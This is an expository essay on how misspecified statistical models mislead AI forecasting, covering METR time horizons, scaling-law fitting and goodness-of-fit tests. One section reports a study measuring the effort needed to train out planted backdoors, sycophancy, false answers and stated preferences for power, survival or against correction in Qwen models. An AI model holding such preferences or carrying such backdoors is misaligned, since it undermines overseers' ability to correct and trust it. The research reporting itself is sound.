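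The curve also leaves out differences between tasks of the same length. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, passed every attempt on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent chance of about 50%, eight attempts would all succeed or all fail on only about one task in 100. One of METR's alternative curves lets the chance of success vary between tasks, but with the amount of variation METR chose, the figure is still only about one in 20. Retrying a failed task will therefore often waste a user's time. In the statistical analysis, the bootstrap accounts for these differences between tasks reasonably well, because it resamples whole tasks and not just attempts.

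Ududec found further evidence of omitted effects in the residuals, which are correlated in blocks, both between systems and between tasks. If the curve captured every systematic effect, one system's residuals would not predict another's. His step-based model removes the pattern between systems but not the one between tasks, and he concludes that the model may still be misspecified in some way.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly. Fithian fitted the spline to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems together with an item response model, which estimates each task's difficulty from the results. Difficulty for AI systems was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore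 much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The resulting horizons also predicted held-out results better than the standard ones.

If a five-minute task is about as hard for an AI system as a 30-minute one, some failures on tasks under 15 minutes come from real difficulty rather than carelessness. A reliability ceiling would wrongly attribute these failures to carelessness, while the spline would account for the difficulty. The 66 shortest tasks can be used to distinguish the two explanations because they lie below the flat region.

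METR's researchers concede much of this. One says in the note that a spline constrained to fall as tasks get longer would be better than a logistic curve, at least for high success rates. METR had not used one partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand, partly because the suite was too small to support more parameters, and partly because of computing time, since reproducing the analysis takes about 300,000 fits. Another METR researcher, replying to critics in a personal capacity, said that many different curves give the same exponential trend. The original paper set out to measure that trend, and the evidence supports METR here. Horizons have grown by a factor of thousands since 2019, so an error of 30% in one of them hardly affects the trend, though it matters a good deal to anyone asking whether the latest system is ahead of it. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on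 this point: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

METR's largest revisions have been to the tasks. The suite in the March study dates from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 earlier horizons and found that the new values mostly fell within the old intervals. By May the strongest systems had outgrown this suite too, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. Six weeks earlier, Fithian had recommended reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report in *MIT Technology Review* that describes new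 tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones that depend on judgment. In one, AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff to assess, and the staff found none of them useful.

Longer tasks address the weakness that made Claude Opus 4.6's horizon so sensitive, because once a system has failed enough tasks well beyond its horizon, a few slips on one-minute tasks can't tilt the curve very far. But the lengths of long tasks are also the hardest to measure. For most of the longer tasks in METR's earlier suite, no human attempt had succeeded, so the lengths were only estimates. ErnestScribbler is also concerned that METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks. Their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the error would grow with difficulty, so it could change the doubling time as well as the individual horizons.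 ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release data on who attempted which task, which is needed to test for this error.

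## When several models fit equally well and predict different things

METR could compare success curves only on held-out tasks of up to 30 hours, because its suite had no longer ones. Any analyst who extends a curve past her data has the same problem. Ordinary cross-validation removes points from inside the range of the data and predicts them from neighbours on both sides, so almost any smooth curve with the right level and slope will pass.

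Suppose the logarithm of some quantity follows a parabola over time, and an analyst fits a straight line to three years of evenly spaced data. Within those years, the line is furthest off at the two ends. Three years after the data stop, its error on the log scale is 13 times as large as it was at the ends, so a line that was 20% off there is now wrong by a factor of about 11. With a few dozen noisy observations, the analyst could easily miss the curvature. She can test the line by holding out the latest data instead of random points, but only as far as the held-out data reach.

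### Four trajectories through METR's data

METR estimates a horizon for each system and then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against release date, which gives a doubling time of about four months. A Bayesian reanalysis posted on LessWrong in February 2026 combined the two steps in one item response model:

log-odds of success = a(θ − b)

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, plus a random term for each task that METR's curve does not include.

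The random term was large. One standard deviation of it changes a task's difficulty as much as multiplying the task's length by 4.7. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is therefore as hard for AI systems as a typical 47-minute task. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 22.

The reanalysis then fitted four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The fitted quadratic and power law both gave faster than exponential growth, and the saturating curve levels off. The leave-one-out scores, the sums of the log-probabilities a model assigns to results left out of the fit, differed by at most about six points. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.067 for all four.

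The forecasts differ far more. Take the date when a system would succeed at 80% of tasks that need 125 years of human work, a threshold borrowed from the AI Futures group's forecasts of an automated coder. An equal mix of the quadratic and the power law gives an average date of around April 2031. The straight line puts it about 1.7 years later, and the saturating curve almost never gets there. The choice between these shapes comes down to the analyst's prior. (AI coding assistants chose the priors for the models' parameters, and the analyst judged them reasonable enough.)

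Models with different trajectories can score similarly because each system has its own random departure from the trend, so its results on other tasks largely determine its estimated ability, whatever the trajectory. The score is usually computed by leaving out single results, which mostly tests whether the model can predict one more result for a system already in the data. A forecast is about systems that nobody has tested yet, so to compare trajectories, an analyst would have to leave out all results for the newest systems.

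A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. The analyst refitted all four shapes to the longer series, and their scores moved even closer together, to within about three points. The older data have a visible kink that no single smooth trend fits well. The analyst wanted to try two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, but did not because the fits take so long to run.

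### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% success at one hour" can mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. The two are equal at 50%, where the effects of hard and easy tasks cancel out. At 80%, hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it, so the marginal horizon is shorter.

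For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gave a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published 15 minutes. For a later system, which the METR researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Someone who wants to know how often a system will finish an hour's work needs the marginal figure, but the reanalysis's estimate of it looks too short.

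The spread in difficulty alone can't explain the gap. If a system always passed tasks below a certain difficulty and always failed those above it, its typical horizon would be the length at which an average task sits exactly at that limit. For four in five tasks to fall below the limit, they would have to be shorter by a factor of 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7. A less sharp cutoff would make the gap smaller. The reanalysis found gaps of more than 20-fold, so something else must contribute. The most likely candidate is the discrimination parameter, which varies from task to task. On a task with low discrimination, even a strong system's predicted chance of success stays well below 100%.

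The post had described METR's own figure as roughly the typical horizon. Two people from METR disagreed because METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task. Near one hour, the curve therefore approximates the average success rate on one-hour tasks, including hard ones, which is close to the marginal definition. The analyst conceded that METR's figure is not the typical horizon but doubted that it is the marginal one either, since METR never explicitly averages over the task differences. METR's side seems to have the stronger argument, to the extent that a two-parameter curve can match the true average.

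A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's, while the reanalysis had put one system's horizon at about an eighth of METR's. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose lengths researchers had guessed rather than measured. He recalled that, for some tasks with both a guess and a measured time, only 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time. The reanalysis treated errors in these guesses as real variation in difficulty, while his model defined the horizon only on tasks that people had completed. The analyst agreed that this could explain the reanalysis's shorter horizons.

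These disagreements matter less for long-range forecasts than for estimates of a single system's horizon. With a four-month doubling time, a tenfold difference in the horizon equals about 13 months of progress. In the 125-year example, switching from the marginal to the typical definition moves the average date by only 0.9 years, to June 2030.

### Sigmoid or exponential

Another paper from February 2026 fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, to METR's horizons and placed the inflection point, after which growth slows, in the past. The paper offered the curve as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of its own.

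The standard sigmoid is h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. Long before t₀, it is almost identical to the exponential K e^(r(t − t₀)). When the sigmoid has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11% higher. At the inflection point the exponential is twice as high, but METR's interval for a single system can be wider than this twofold gap, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6.

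A sigmoid makes a prediction that is easy to check. The horizon at the inflection point is half the ceiling, so it can double only once more. If the inflection point had already passed when GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, no later system on the curve could exceed about 4.6 hours, which is below the 5-hour lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Unless METR's estimates are badly off, this rules out an inflection that early, but not a later one. A curve that levels off on the log scale, like the saturating trajectory in the reanalysis, is much harder to exclude because it allows many more doublings.

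### Near-equal fits of a scaling law

AI developers face a similar problem when they use small training runs to predict the results of large ones. The most widely used formula comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). The analyst fits the five constants E, A, α, B and β, where E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

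Fitting can go wrong in three ways. The optimiser may stop short of the best fit, very different fits may match the data equally well, or the true curve may not have the assumed form. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents a method for measuring the first two problems.

The standard procedure runs a local optimiser from a grid of starting points and keeps the best result, but this doesn't show how much better another fit could be. Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the space of possible constants into boxes. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss at every training point, so two opposite corners of a box give the lowest and highest predictions anywhere inside it. If an observed loss lies outside that range, every fit in the box misses it by at least its distance from the range. Adding up these minimum errors gives a lower bound on the total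 error of any fit in the box. The algorithm discards boxes whose lower bound is higher than the error of the best fit found so far and splits the rest, until no remaining box could contain a noticeably better fit.

They applied this to four published sets of 81 to 149 training runs each. The standard procedure, which uses 3,125 starting points, produced fits with errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Adding starting points usually helped, but on data from Meta's Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

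To isolate the ambiguity, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten data points with 2% noise and fitted a simpler law, L = E + A/C^α, where C is training compute. They found two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. The algorithm can also search for the highest and lowest predictions among all fits within 1% of the best. This gives a certified prediction envelope, a range that provably contains every such fit's prediction. At that same compute, the envelope ran from a loss of 0.120 to 0.239. This twofold range in loss corresponds to a much larger range in compute because the curves are nearly flat there.

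On the four real datasets, fits at least as good as the standard one differed by between 14-fold and 146-fold in implied compute, again at 300 times the largest run. These ranges are not certified, because a full search over the five constants required too much computation. A local search found the extremes, so the true ranges at that level of error could be wider. The ranges also partly reflect imperfect optimisation, because the standard fits set the allowed error, and a better optimiser would lower it and rule out some of the disagreement.

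The envelope doesn't account for noise either. The 1% tolerance is a convention rather than a confidence level, and a second set of training runs would give a different envelope.

The certified range, 0.120 to 0.239, also covers only curves of the chosen form. The synthetic data came from two power laws joined at a kink, with an exponent of 0.47 below it and 0.33 above. At the target compute, the published formula gives a true loss of 0.045, well below that range. The true curve flattens at the kink and then keeps falling at a steady rate. The fitted law has to produce most of that flattening with the constant E, so its predictions level off too early.

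Too little tuning can also distort the data used to fit a scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the researchers varied how many settings of training parameters, such as the learning rate, they tried for each model size. With four or 16 settings per size, they could not fit a reliable scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Tuning every size equally lightly will therefore probably make small models look worse than they should and exaggerate the benefit of scale.

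### A better form for the same data

In the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of extra data doesn't depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption and found that the two interact. They proposed a law with one more constant:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. They fitted both laws to two large grids of training runs, one from an earlier study called Farseer and their own, SK-Grid. The table gives the average percentage error in predicted loss.

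| Runs predicted | Farseer, Chinchilla law | Farseer, Skaling law | SK-Grid, Chinchilla law | SK-Grid, Skaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from inside the grid | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond the grid in both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

Inside the grid, the Chinchilla law explained over 99% of the variation in held-out losses on both datasets, which would satisfy most analysts. But its residuals were small in the middle and grew towards the corners, where a small model had a lot of data or a large one had little. Residuals at neighbouring corners had opposite signs. An analyst could have found the fault by sorting the residuals, as in the two-type example.

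The largest improvement, from 5.17% to 0.70%, is based on only three training runs. The new law hardly helped on Farseer's seven far runs. It also gained little on Farseer's code data and on the original Chinchilla measurements, where k was between 0.77 and 0.90, compared with 0.31 to 0.45 on the main grids. Extra flexibility alone doesn't explain the gains, though. A law with nine constants did worse than the Skaling law almost everywhere, perhaps partly because it is harder to fit.

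Even the better form leaves the loss floor E uncertain. On the full Farseer grid, the estimated E fell from 0.45 to 0.03, but Videau and colleagues don't conclude that loss can fall almost to zero. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so a lower k and a higher E can produce nearly the same curve. The choice of form also affects how much data to use per parameter. One order of magnitude beyond the Farseer data, the recommended amounts under the two laws differ about tenfold.

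### Why a fitted power law can understate a growing risk

In the synthetic example, the fitted law predicted too much loss at scale. For safety problems, predicting too little is more worrying, and this can happen whenever a total is the sum of parts that grow at different rates.

Suppose the number of failures in a model of size N is

F(N) = N^0.5 + 0.01N

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line through the points at N = 1 and N = 100 has a slope of log(11/1.01)/log(100), or about 0.519, so the fitted law is 1.01 × N^0.519.

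| N | True F(N) | Fitted power law | Share from the 0.01N term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 3% |
| 100 | 11 | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 120 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 1,300 | 91% |

Between N = 1 and N = 100, the line is never more than about 2% off, which few experiments could detect. At N = 1,000,000, it is too low by a factor of more than eight, because a kind of failure that made up 1% of the total in the smallest model makes up most of the total at that size.

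Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint, proves the general result. For a sum of terms a_r N^(α_r) with positive coefficients, the slope on log axes at any size is

slope = Σ w_r α_r

where w_r is the share of the total that comes from term r. As N grows, the faster-growing terms take a larger share, so the slope rises. Its rate of increase with log N equals the weighted variance of the exponents, which is zero only if all the exponents are the same. The curve therefore bends upwards, and a straight line fitted by least squares to smaller sizes lies below it at every larger size.

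The bias is worse if the tests miss kinds of failure that grow at least as fast as the rest. It can disappear or reverse if some failures level off or vanish as models get larger, because the total is then no longer a sum of rising power laws.

### Measured exponents for alignment

Canale also measured some of these exponents. He defines the alignment burden of a risk as the effort needed to reduce the failure rate of a model of size N to a fixed level, and models it as a power law in N with exponent α. If the training budget grows in proportion to N, an exponent below 1 means that corrections take up a smaller share of the budget as models grow. He preregistered his analyses and counted a risk as "scaling helps" only if its whole interval lay below 0.9. The intervals in the table are widened to account for multiple comparisons.

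| What the training had to correct | Models | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam classifiers fooled by adversarial text | Pythia, 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Stated preferences for power, wealth or survival, or against correction | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
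| Agreeing with whatever view the user states | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | Not estimable | – | Undetermined |

The Pythia figure comes from a reanalysis of other researchers' data, in which the smallest models were trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five. That difference probably biases the exponent downwards. For Qwen2.5, Canale trained small add-on adapters himself, using the same recipe at every size. He could not estimate an exponent for the backdoor with an unknown trigger because safety training failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

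The slopes on Qwen2.5 rise with size, as the theorem predicts for a sum of power laws. In exploratory fits that start at 7 billion parameters, the exponent rises from −0.05 to 0.63 for false answers and from 0.48 to 0.59 for stated preferences. At 72 billion, the estimated slope is 1.15 for false answers (interval 0.04 to 2.34) and 0.99 for stated preferences (interval 0.63 to 1.33), so the burden may be growing as fast as the budget at the top of the range. Rising slopes don't prove that the burden is a sum of power laws, since other curves also bend upwards.

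The result for false answers also depends on the target. Larger models start with fewer false answers (12% at 72 billion parameters, compared with 53% at 0.5 billion), so they need little correction to reach the 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 for the original target under the same scoring, and the verdict became undetermined. Both favourable verdicts on Qwen2.5 held up in a registered replication on a second family, Qwen3, with up to 14 billion parameters. However, the verdict for stated preferences depended on the smallest model. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

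All the Qwen tests except the backdoor tests used two-choice questions, so some of the training may have taught the format rather than the behaviour. The burden also leaves out the work of finding the failures. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. If burdens are sums of power laws, a finding that they grow faster than the budget would still hold when extrapolated to larger models, while a finding that scaling helps might not.

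## Tests that detect a wrong model, and what they miss

Videau and colleagues found the fault in the Chinchilla law by looking at where its residuals were large. Statisticians have many such checks, each of which detects some kinds of error and misses others. To interpret a passed check, readers need to know which errors it could have caught.

### Residuals and grouped success rates

The simplest check is to average the residuals (the data minus the model's predictions) at each value of a recorded variable, such as task length or subject. If the model is right, the averages scatter around zero. A slope, a bend or a run of averages with the same sign suggests that the model has left something out. Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, write that a correct model's residuals should also be uncorrelated with one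 another, while a misspecified model's usually are not. For the same reason, researchers who fit ability scores to benchmarks map which questions have correlated residuals. None of these checks helps with an effect that depends on a variable nobody recorded.

A single pass or failure carries very little information, so the analyst usually groups attempts and compares the predicted number of failures with the observed one. Suppose she has fitted success curves with one slope for all systems, and this is how one system did on 800 attempts:

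| Human time | Attempts | Failures predicted | Failures seen | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 200 | 1 | 12 | 121.6 |
| 1 to 15 minutes | 200 | 20 | 13 | 2.7 |
| 15 minutes to 2 hours | 200 | 60 | 58 | 0.1 |
| Over 2 hours | 200 | 120 | 118 | 0.1 |

The predicted and observed totals are both 201, because the fit forces them to match. The last column comes from Pearson's chi-square statistic, the oldest goodness-of-fit test:

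X² = Σ (o − e)² / [e(1 − e/n)]

Here o is the observed count in a group, e is the expected count and n is the number of attempts. The total is 124.5, and a correct model would rarely give more than 8. But if the analyst merges the top two rows, the excess on trivial tasks and the shortfall on short ones nearly cancel. She then has 25 failures where the curve predicts 21, so the statistic falls to 1.0 and the curve passes the test.

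The chi-square test also needs a reasonable number of expected successes and failures in every group. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, explains that the test breaks down when an input is continuous, because almost every observation then has its own value and forms a group of one. He compared about 30 alternatives and found five that often caught wrong models without raising too many false alarms. He still recommends plotting predicted against observed rates, because plots revealed faults that the formal tests missed. But Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari (2026), in *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests*, object that plots give the analyst no rule for deciding whether a pattern is real.

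### Twelve failures in 200 easy attempts

In the top row of the table, the curve predicts 99.5% success, or one failure in 200 attempts, but the system failed 12 times. The chi-square approximation gives a probability of about 10⁻²⁸ for a result this bad, but it is unreliable when only one failure is expected. The exact binomial calculation gives about six in ten billion. That still looks conclusive, but the calculation treats the attempts as independent.

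Suppose the 200 attempts were 20 at each of ten tasks, and that about one task in 120 has a fault that makes the system fail it 60% of the time, while the system never fails the others. The average failure rate is still 0.5%, as the curve predicts, but the chance of 12 or more failures is about 5%, because one faulty task among the ten is often enough to produce them. That many failures would then be little evidence against the curve, and the wrong assumption may be that the attempts are independent.

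The analyst can check this by counting the failures on each task. If the 12 failures were independent, they would fall on about seven of the ten tasks. If all 12 fell on one task, the other 180 attempts contain no failures, which is consistent with the 0.9 the curve predicts, so she should inspect that task before she changes the curve. If they are spread over seven or eight tasks, the curve predicts too few failures on easy tasks, and a reliability ceiling is a plausible correction.

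### White's information-matrix test

Halbert White's 1982 paper, the source of the sandwich formula, also introduced a test that compares the formula's two ingredients, the curvature J and the squared slopes V. If they differ by more than chance would produce, that is evidence of misspecification. The analyst needs only the fitted model and its derivatives, without a rival model or any grouping.

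With several parameters, J and V are matrices, and comparing them entry by entry takes 55 comparisons for ten parameters and 1,275 for 50. Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari reduce this to one number, the average ratio of J to V, which should be 1. But the average can be 1 even when J and V differ. If the ratio is 1.5 for one parameter and 0.5 for another, the average is exactly 1 and the model passes. They therefore offer a second test that also uses the reverse ratios, which average 1.33 in this case. They tried both tests on simulated answers to 15 questions about subtracting fractions, using models that deliberately left out one, two or three of the five skills the questions require. They report good power and accurate false-alarm rates.

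J and V can agree perfectly even when the model is wrong. For a model with a single success rate, they are equal whatever the data, so the test can never reject that model. An analyst can at least detect dependence by adding up the slopes within each task before squaring them. If she fits a single rate to the 200 easy attempts and all 12 failures come from one task, this version of V is about 11 times J.

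When applied to success curves, the test mainly checks the middle of the curve. *A Simple and Powerful Diagnostic Test for Binary Choice Models* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it puts almost no weight on observations where the model is nearly certain of the outcome. In a logistic model, the weight is roughly the squared log-odds times p(1 − p), which is 0.43 for an attempt predicted to succeed 90% of the time, 0.14 at 99.5% and 0.008 at 99.99%. A few careless slips can still register, because a failure at 99.99% adds a great deal to V. Ji and colleagues propose a separate test that uses only the most extreme inputs among the failures. It is designed to detect a failure rate that falls slowly, as it does under the Cauchy curve that METR tried. In data on firms' decisions to innovate, this test rejected the thin tails of the standard models.

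### Testing for a particular omission

An analyst who suspects a particular omission can add a parameter for it and test whether the parameter is zero. For a likelihood-ratio test, she fits the model with and without the parameter and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. In large samples, if the smaller model is correct, the result exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Adding the task-type parameter c to the one-rate model gives a result of 4,101.

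For a score test, she fits only the smaller model and calculates how steeply the log-likelihood would rise if the new parameter moved away from zero. She squares this slope and divides the result by the slope's expected variance, which gives 3,750 in the same example. The score test is convenient when the larger model is slow to fit.

Both tests are powerful because each checks for one specific kind of error, but they miss nearly all others. A test for an effect of programming language won't reveal an effect of task length unless the two are related. Some parameters also need a different threshold. For example, a lapse rate can't be negative, so when there are no lapses, about half of all samples give an estimate of exactly zero, and the 5% threshold drops from 3.84 to 2.71.

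### Simulating from the fitted model

A good model should generate data that look like the real data. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a dataset the size of the real one with each draw, and calculates a statistic for the real data and for each simulated dataset. If the real value is far in the tail of the simulated values, the model fails to reproduce the feature that the statistic measures.

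Whether a test detects a wrong model depends on the choice of statistic. The one-rate model reproduces the total number of passes perfectly but would badly mispredict the number of passes among type A tasks. For the 200 easy attempts, a useful statistic is the largest number of failures on any one task. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe models of social networks that matched the observed averages, and so would have passed a test based only on them, even though the simulated networks came in two kinds, both very unlike the real network.

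Some statisticians think these checks have too little power, because the data have already shaped the posterior, which pulls the simulations towards the real dataset and makes a failure harder to find. Gelman and Shalizi leave that argument open, but they say all sides agree that the checks are meant to reject a model without having to name an alternative.

Simulation can also show how much damage a particular error would do. Lei and colleagues took one published model of a human heart cell as the truth and generated voltage recordings from it. Fitting the same model to the recordings recovered its parameters, so the data were informative enough to identify them. They then fitted a second published model, which describes five of the cell's electrical currents slightly differently. It matched the recordings extremely well. It also passed a validation test, correctly predicting the voltage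 when the simulated heart beat twice as fast.

Lei and colleagues then used the second model to predict what happens when a drug blocks 75% of a certain potassium current, which is the kind of question drug-safety researchers ask. In the true model, the block makes each electrical pulse last a little longer, but the fitted model predicted that the cell would never return to its resting voltage. They plotted 200 predictions from the posterior to show the uncertainty, and the lines were so close together that they looked like one. The one warning sign in the fit was that two parameters had reached the lowest values the prior allowed, a tenth of their true values.

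An evaluator could do the same with a success curve by simulating a system with a known horizon and slip rate, then comparing the fitted horizon with the true one. This measures bias only from the kinds of error she thought to simulate.

### What to hold out

The heart-cell model passed because the held-out data were too similar to the data used for fitting. Lei and colleagues recommend using validation data that are as different as possible from the fitting data and as close as possible to the intended use.

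An analyst can hold out AI evaluation data at several levels. If she holds out single attempts, the data usually still include seven other attempts at the same task. A model with a separate difficulty parameter for each task will then predict the held-out attempt well, even if it is quite wrong about how difficulty depends on task length. Holding out whole tasks tests that relation. Holding out task families, as METR did, tests whether the relation carries over to unfamiliar kinds of work. To test an extrapolation, she has to hold out the longest tasks, the newest systems or the largest training runs.

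Whether a model passes can depend on the level at which the analyst holds out data. The one-rate model passes when she holds out random attempts, but when she holds out all of type B, it predicts 90% success where the true rate is 30%. This failure is easy to see, but she can only hold out types of task that she has.

### When a rejection means little

With enough data, a goodness-of-fit test will reject almost any model. The statistician Joseph Berkson complained in 1938 that the chi-square test was sure to reject a normal curve fitted to some 200,000 real measurements of anything. He called this "no test at all", since the analyst knows the result in advance.

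*Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009) measures misfit by the number of observations at which a test rejects the model half of the time. Its example is the blood pressure of 1,239 women, which looks normal except in the tails. On the full sample, the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects normality with a p-value of 0.0016. On smaller samples drawn from the same data, it rejects half of the time at 315 observations but only 13% of the time at 100, so the normal curve is a good description for anyone working with samples of 100.

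This number depends on the test, and the Shapiro–Wilk test gives 220 here. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also rather weak in the tails, so it is a poor choice for studying rare extremes. It can also reject a model for trivial reasons such as rounding. In another of Lindsay and Liu's datasets, the heights of 2,603 women passed the test with a p-value above 0.10. When they rounded the heights to whole centimetres, the p-value fell to 0.000 at three decimal places.

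The number of observations needed to detect a misfit is inversely proportional to the square of its size. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 on the two task types, a score test for c would reject the one-rate model half of the time with about ten attempts. With rates of 0.61 and 0.59, it would need about 9,200. A million attempts would lead to rejection in both cases, but in the second the model is off by one percentage point, which few users would care about. Reporting the size of the misfit, in units that bear on the decision, is therefore more useful than reporting its p-value.

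### Errors that leave no residual

If all the human times in METR's suite were too long by the same factor, as in ErnestScribbler's example, the residuals would not reveal the error. METR's curve depends on a task's human time t only through log h − log t, where h is the model's horizon. The fitted horizon would therefore be too long by the same factor, and every prediction, chi-square statistic and cross-validation score would stay the same. Testing on held-out tasks wouldn't reveal the error either, because their times would contain it too.

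Wilkinson and Lanyon also recommend fitting the model separately to different parts of the data. If the estimates are incompatible, the model is probably wrong. The drop in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on private tasks is a warning of this kind. But this check misses an error that affects all parts equally, because the estimates will still agree with one another. Only information from outside the dataset can expose such an error, for example new timings of the same tasks by people whose skill the evaluator has measured.

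### The best of a wrong set

Comparing models doesn't show that any of them is good. Suppose the analyst of the two-type data considers three values for the single success rate, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and gives them equal prior probability. After 10,000 attempts, the odds in favour of 0.6 over either of the other values are more than 10⁸⁷ to 1, even though 0.6 is the wrong rate for every task in the suite.

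Aki Vehtari points out in *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* that some selection methods are certain to find the true model eventually if it is among the candidates. If it isn't, they eventually put all the weight on the closest candidate, which may be arbitrarily far from the truth. Gelman and Shalizi add that when two candidates are equally close, the posterior can swing between them forever.

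Vehtari advises checking each model on its own first and discarding the bad ones. He would then compare the rest by cross-validation, with an error bar on the difference in scores, and average their predictions if no model is clearly better. Cross-validation needs a larger difference between models to tell them apart, which he describes as a consequence of not trusting any of them.

### The case for checking

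Gelman and Shalizi have met Bayesian statisticians who refused to test their models because they considered a Bayesian model subjective by definition. On the textbook Bayesian view, the analysis ends with the posterior, which already contains anything worth knowing.

They reply that a posterior only redistributes belief among the possibilities that the analyst wrote down. It can't show that all of them are bad, so someone has to check the model against the data separately. They take this from the statistician George Box, who used Bayesian methods to fit a model but not to test its assumptions. Before Box, according to Spanos's *Where do statistical models come from?*, R. A. Fisher had already seen goodness-of-fit testing as the safeguard that made it acceptable to choose a model by judgement.

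According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, passing a test counts in a model's favour when the test is severe, meaning that it would very probably have exposed the error if the error were present. The one-rate model correctly predicted total passes, but this is no evidence for it, because it would have matched the total whatever the rates on the two task types were. If it had passed a comparison of the two types with 5,000 attempts at each, that would be strong evidence against a difference of any practical size.

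Advocates of checking disagree about how much to check. Spanos (2016), in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, holds that inferences usually become untrustworthy if any of the model's assumptions is invalid for the data. Gelman and Shalizi hold that a false assumption can have any effect on the quantity of interest, from none to severe, so they look for the errors that would spoil a particular conclusion. Their approach seems more practical for AI evaluations, because some assumption is certain to be false. But it requires the evaluator to know what she will use the result for.

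### Checking and rebuilding with the same data

After a failed check, the analyst usually changes the model. In the 1990s Gelman and a colleague studied how redrawing electoral districts affects the advantage of one party over another. They started with the standard model, in which redistricting shifts the advantage by a constant amount. A graph showed that this model didn't fit, so they let the slope differ between states that had redrawn their districts and states that had not. They then found that the main effect of redistricting was to reduce partisan bias, whichever party the bias had favoured, which the standard model could not have shown.

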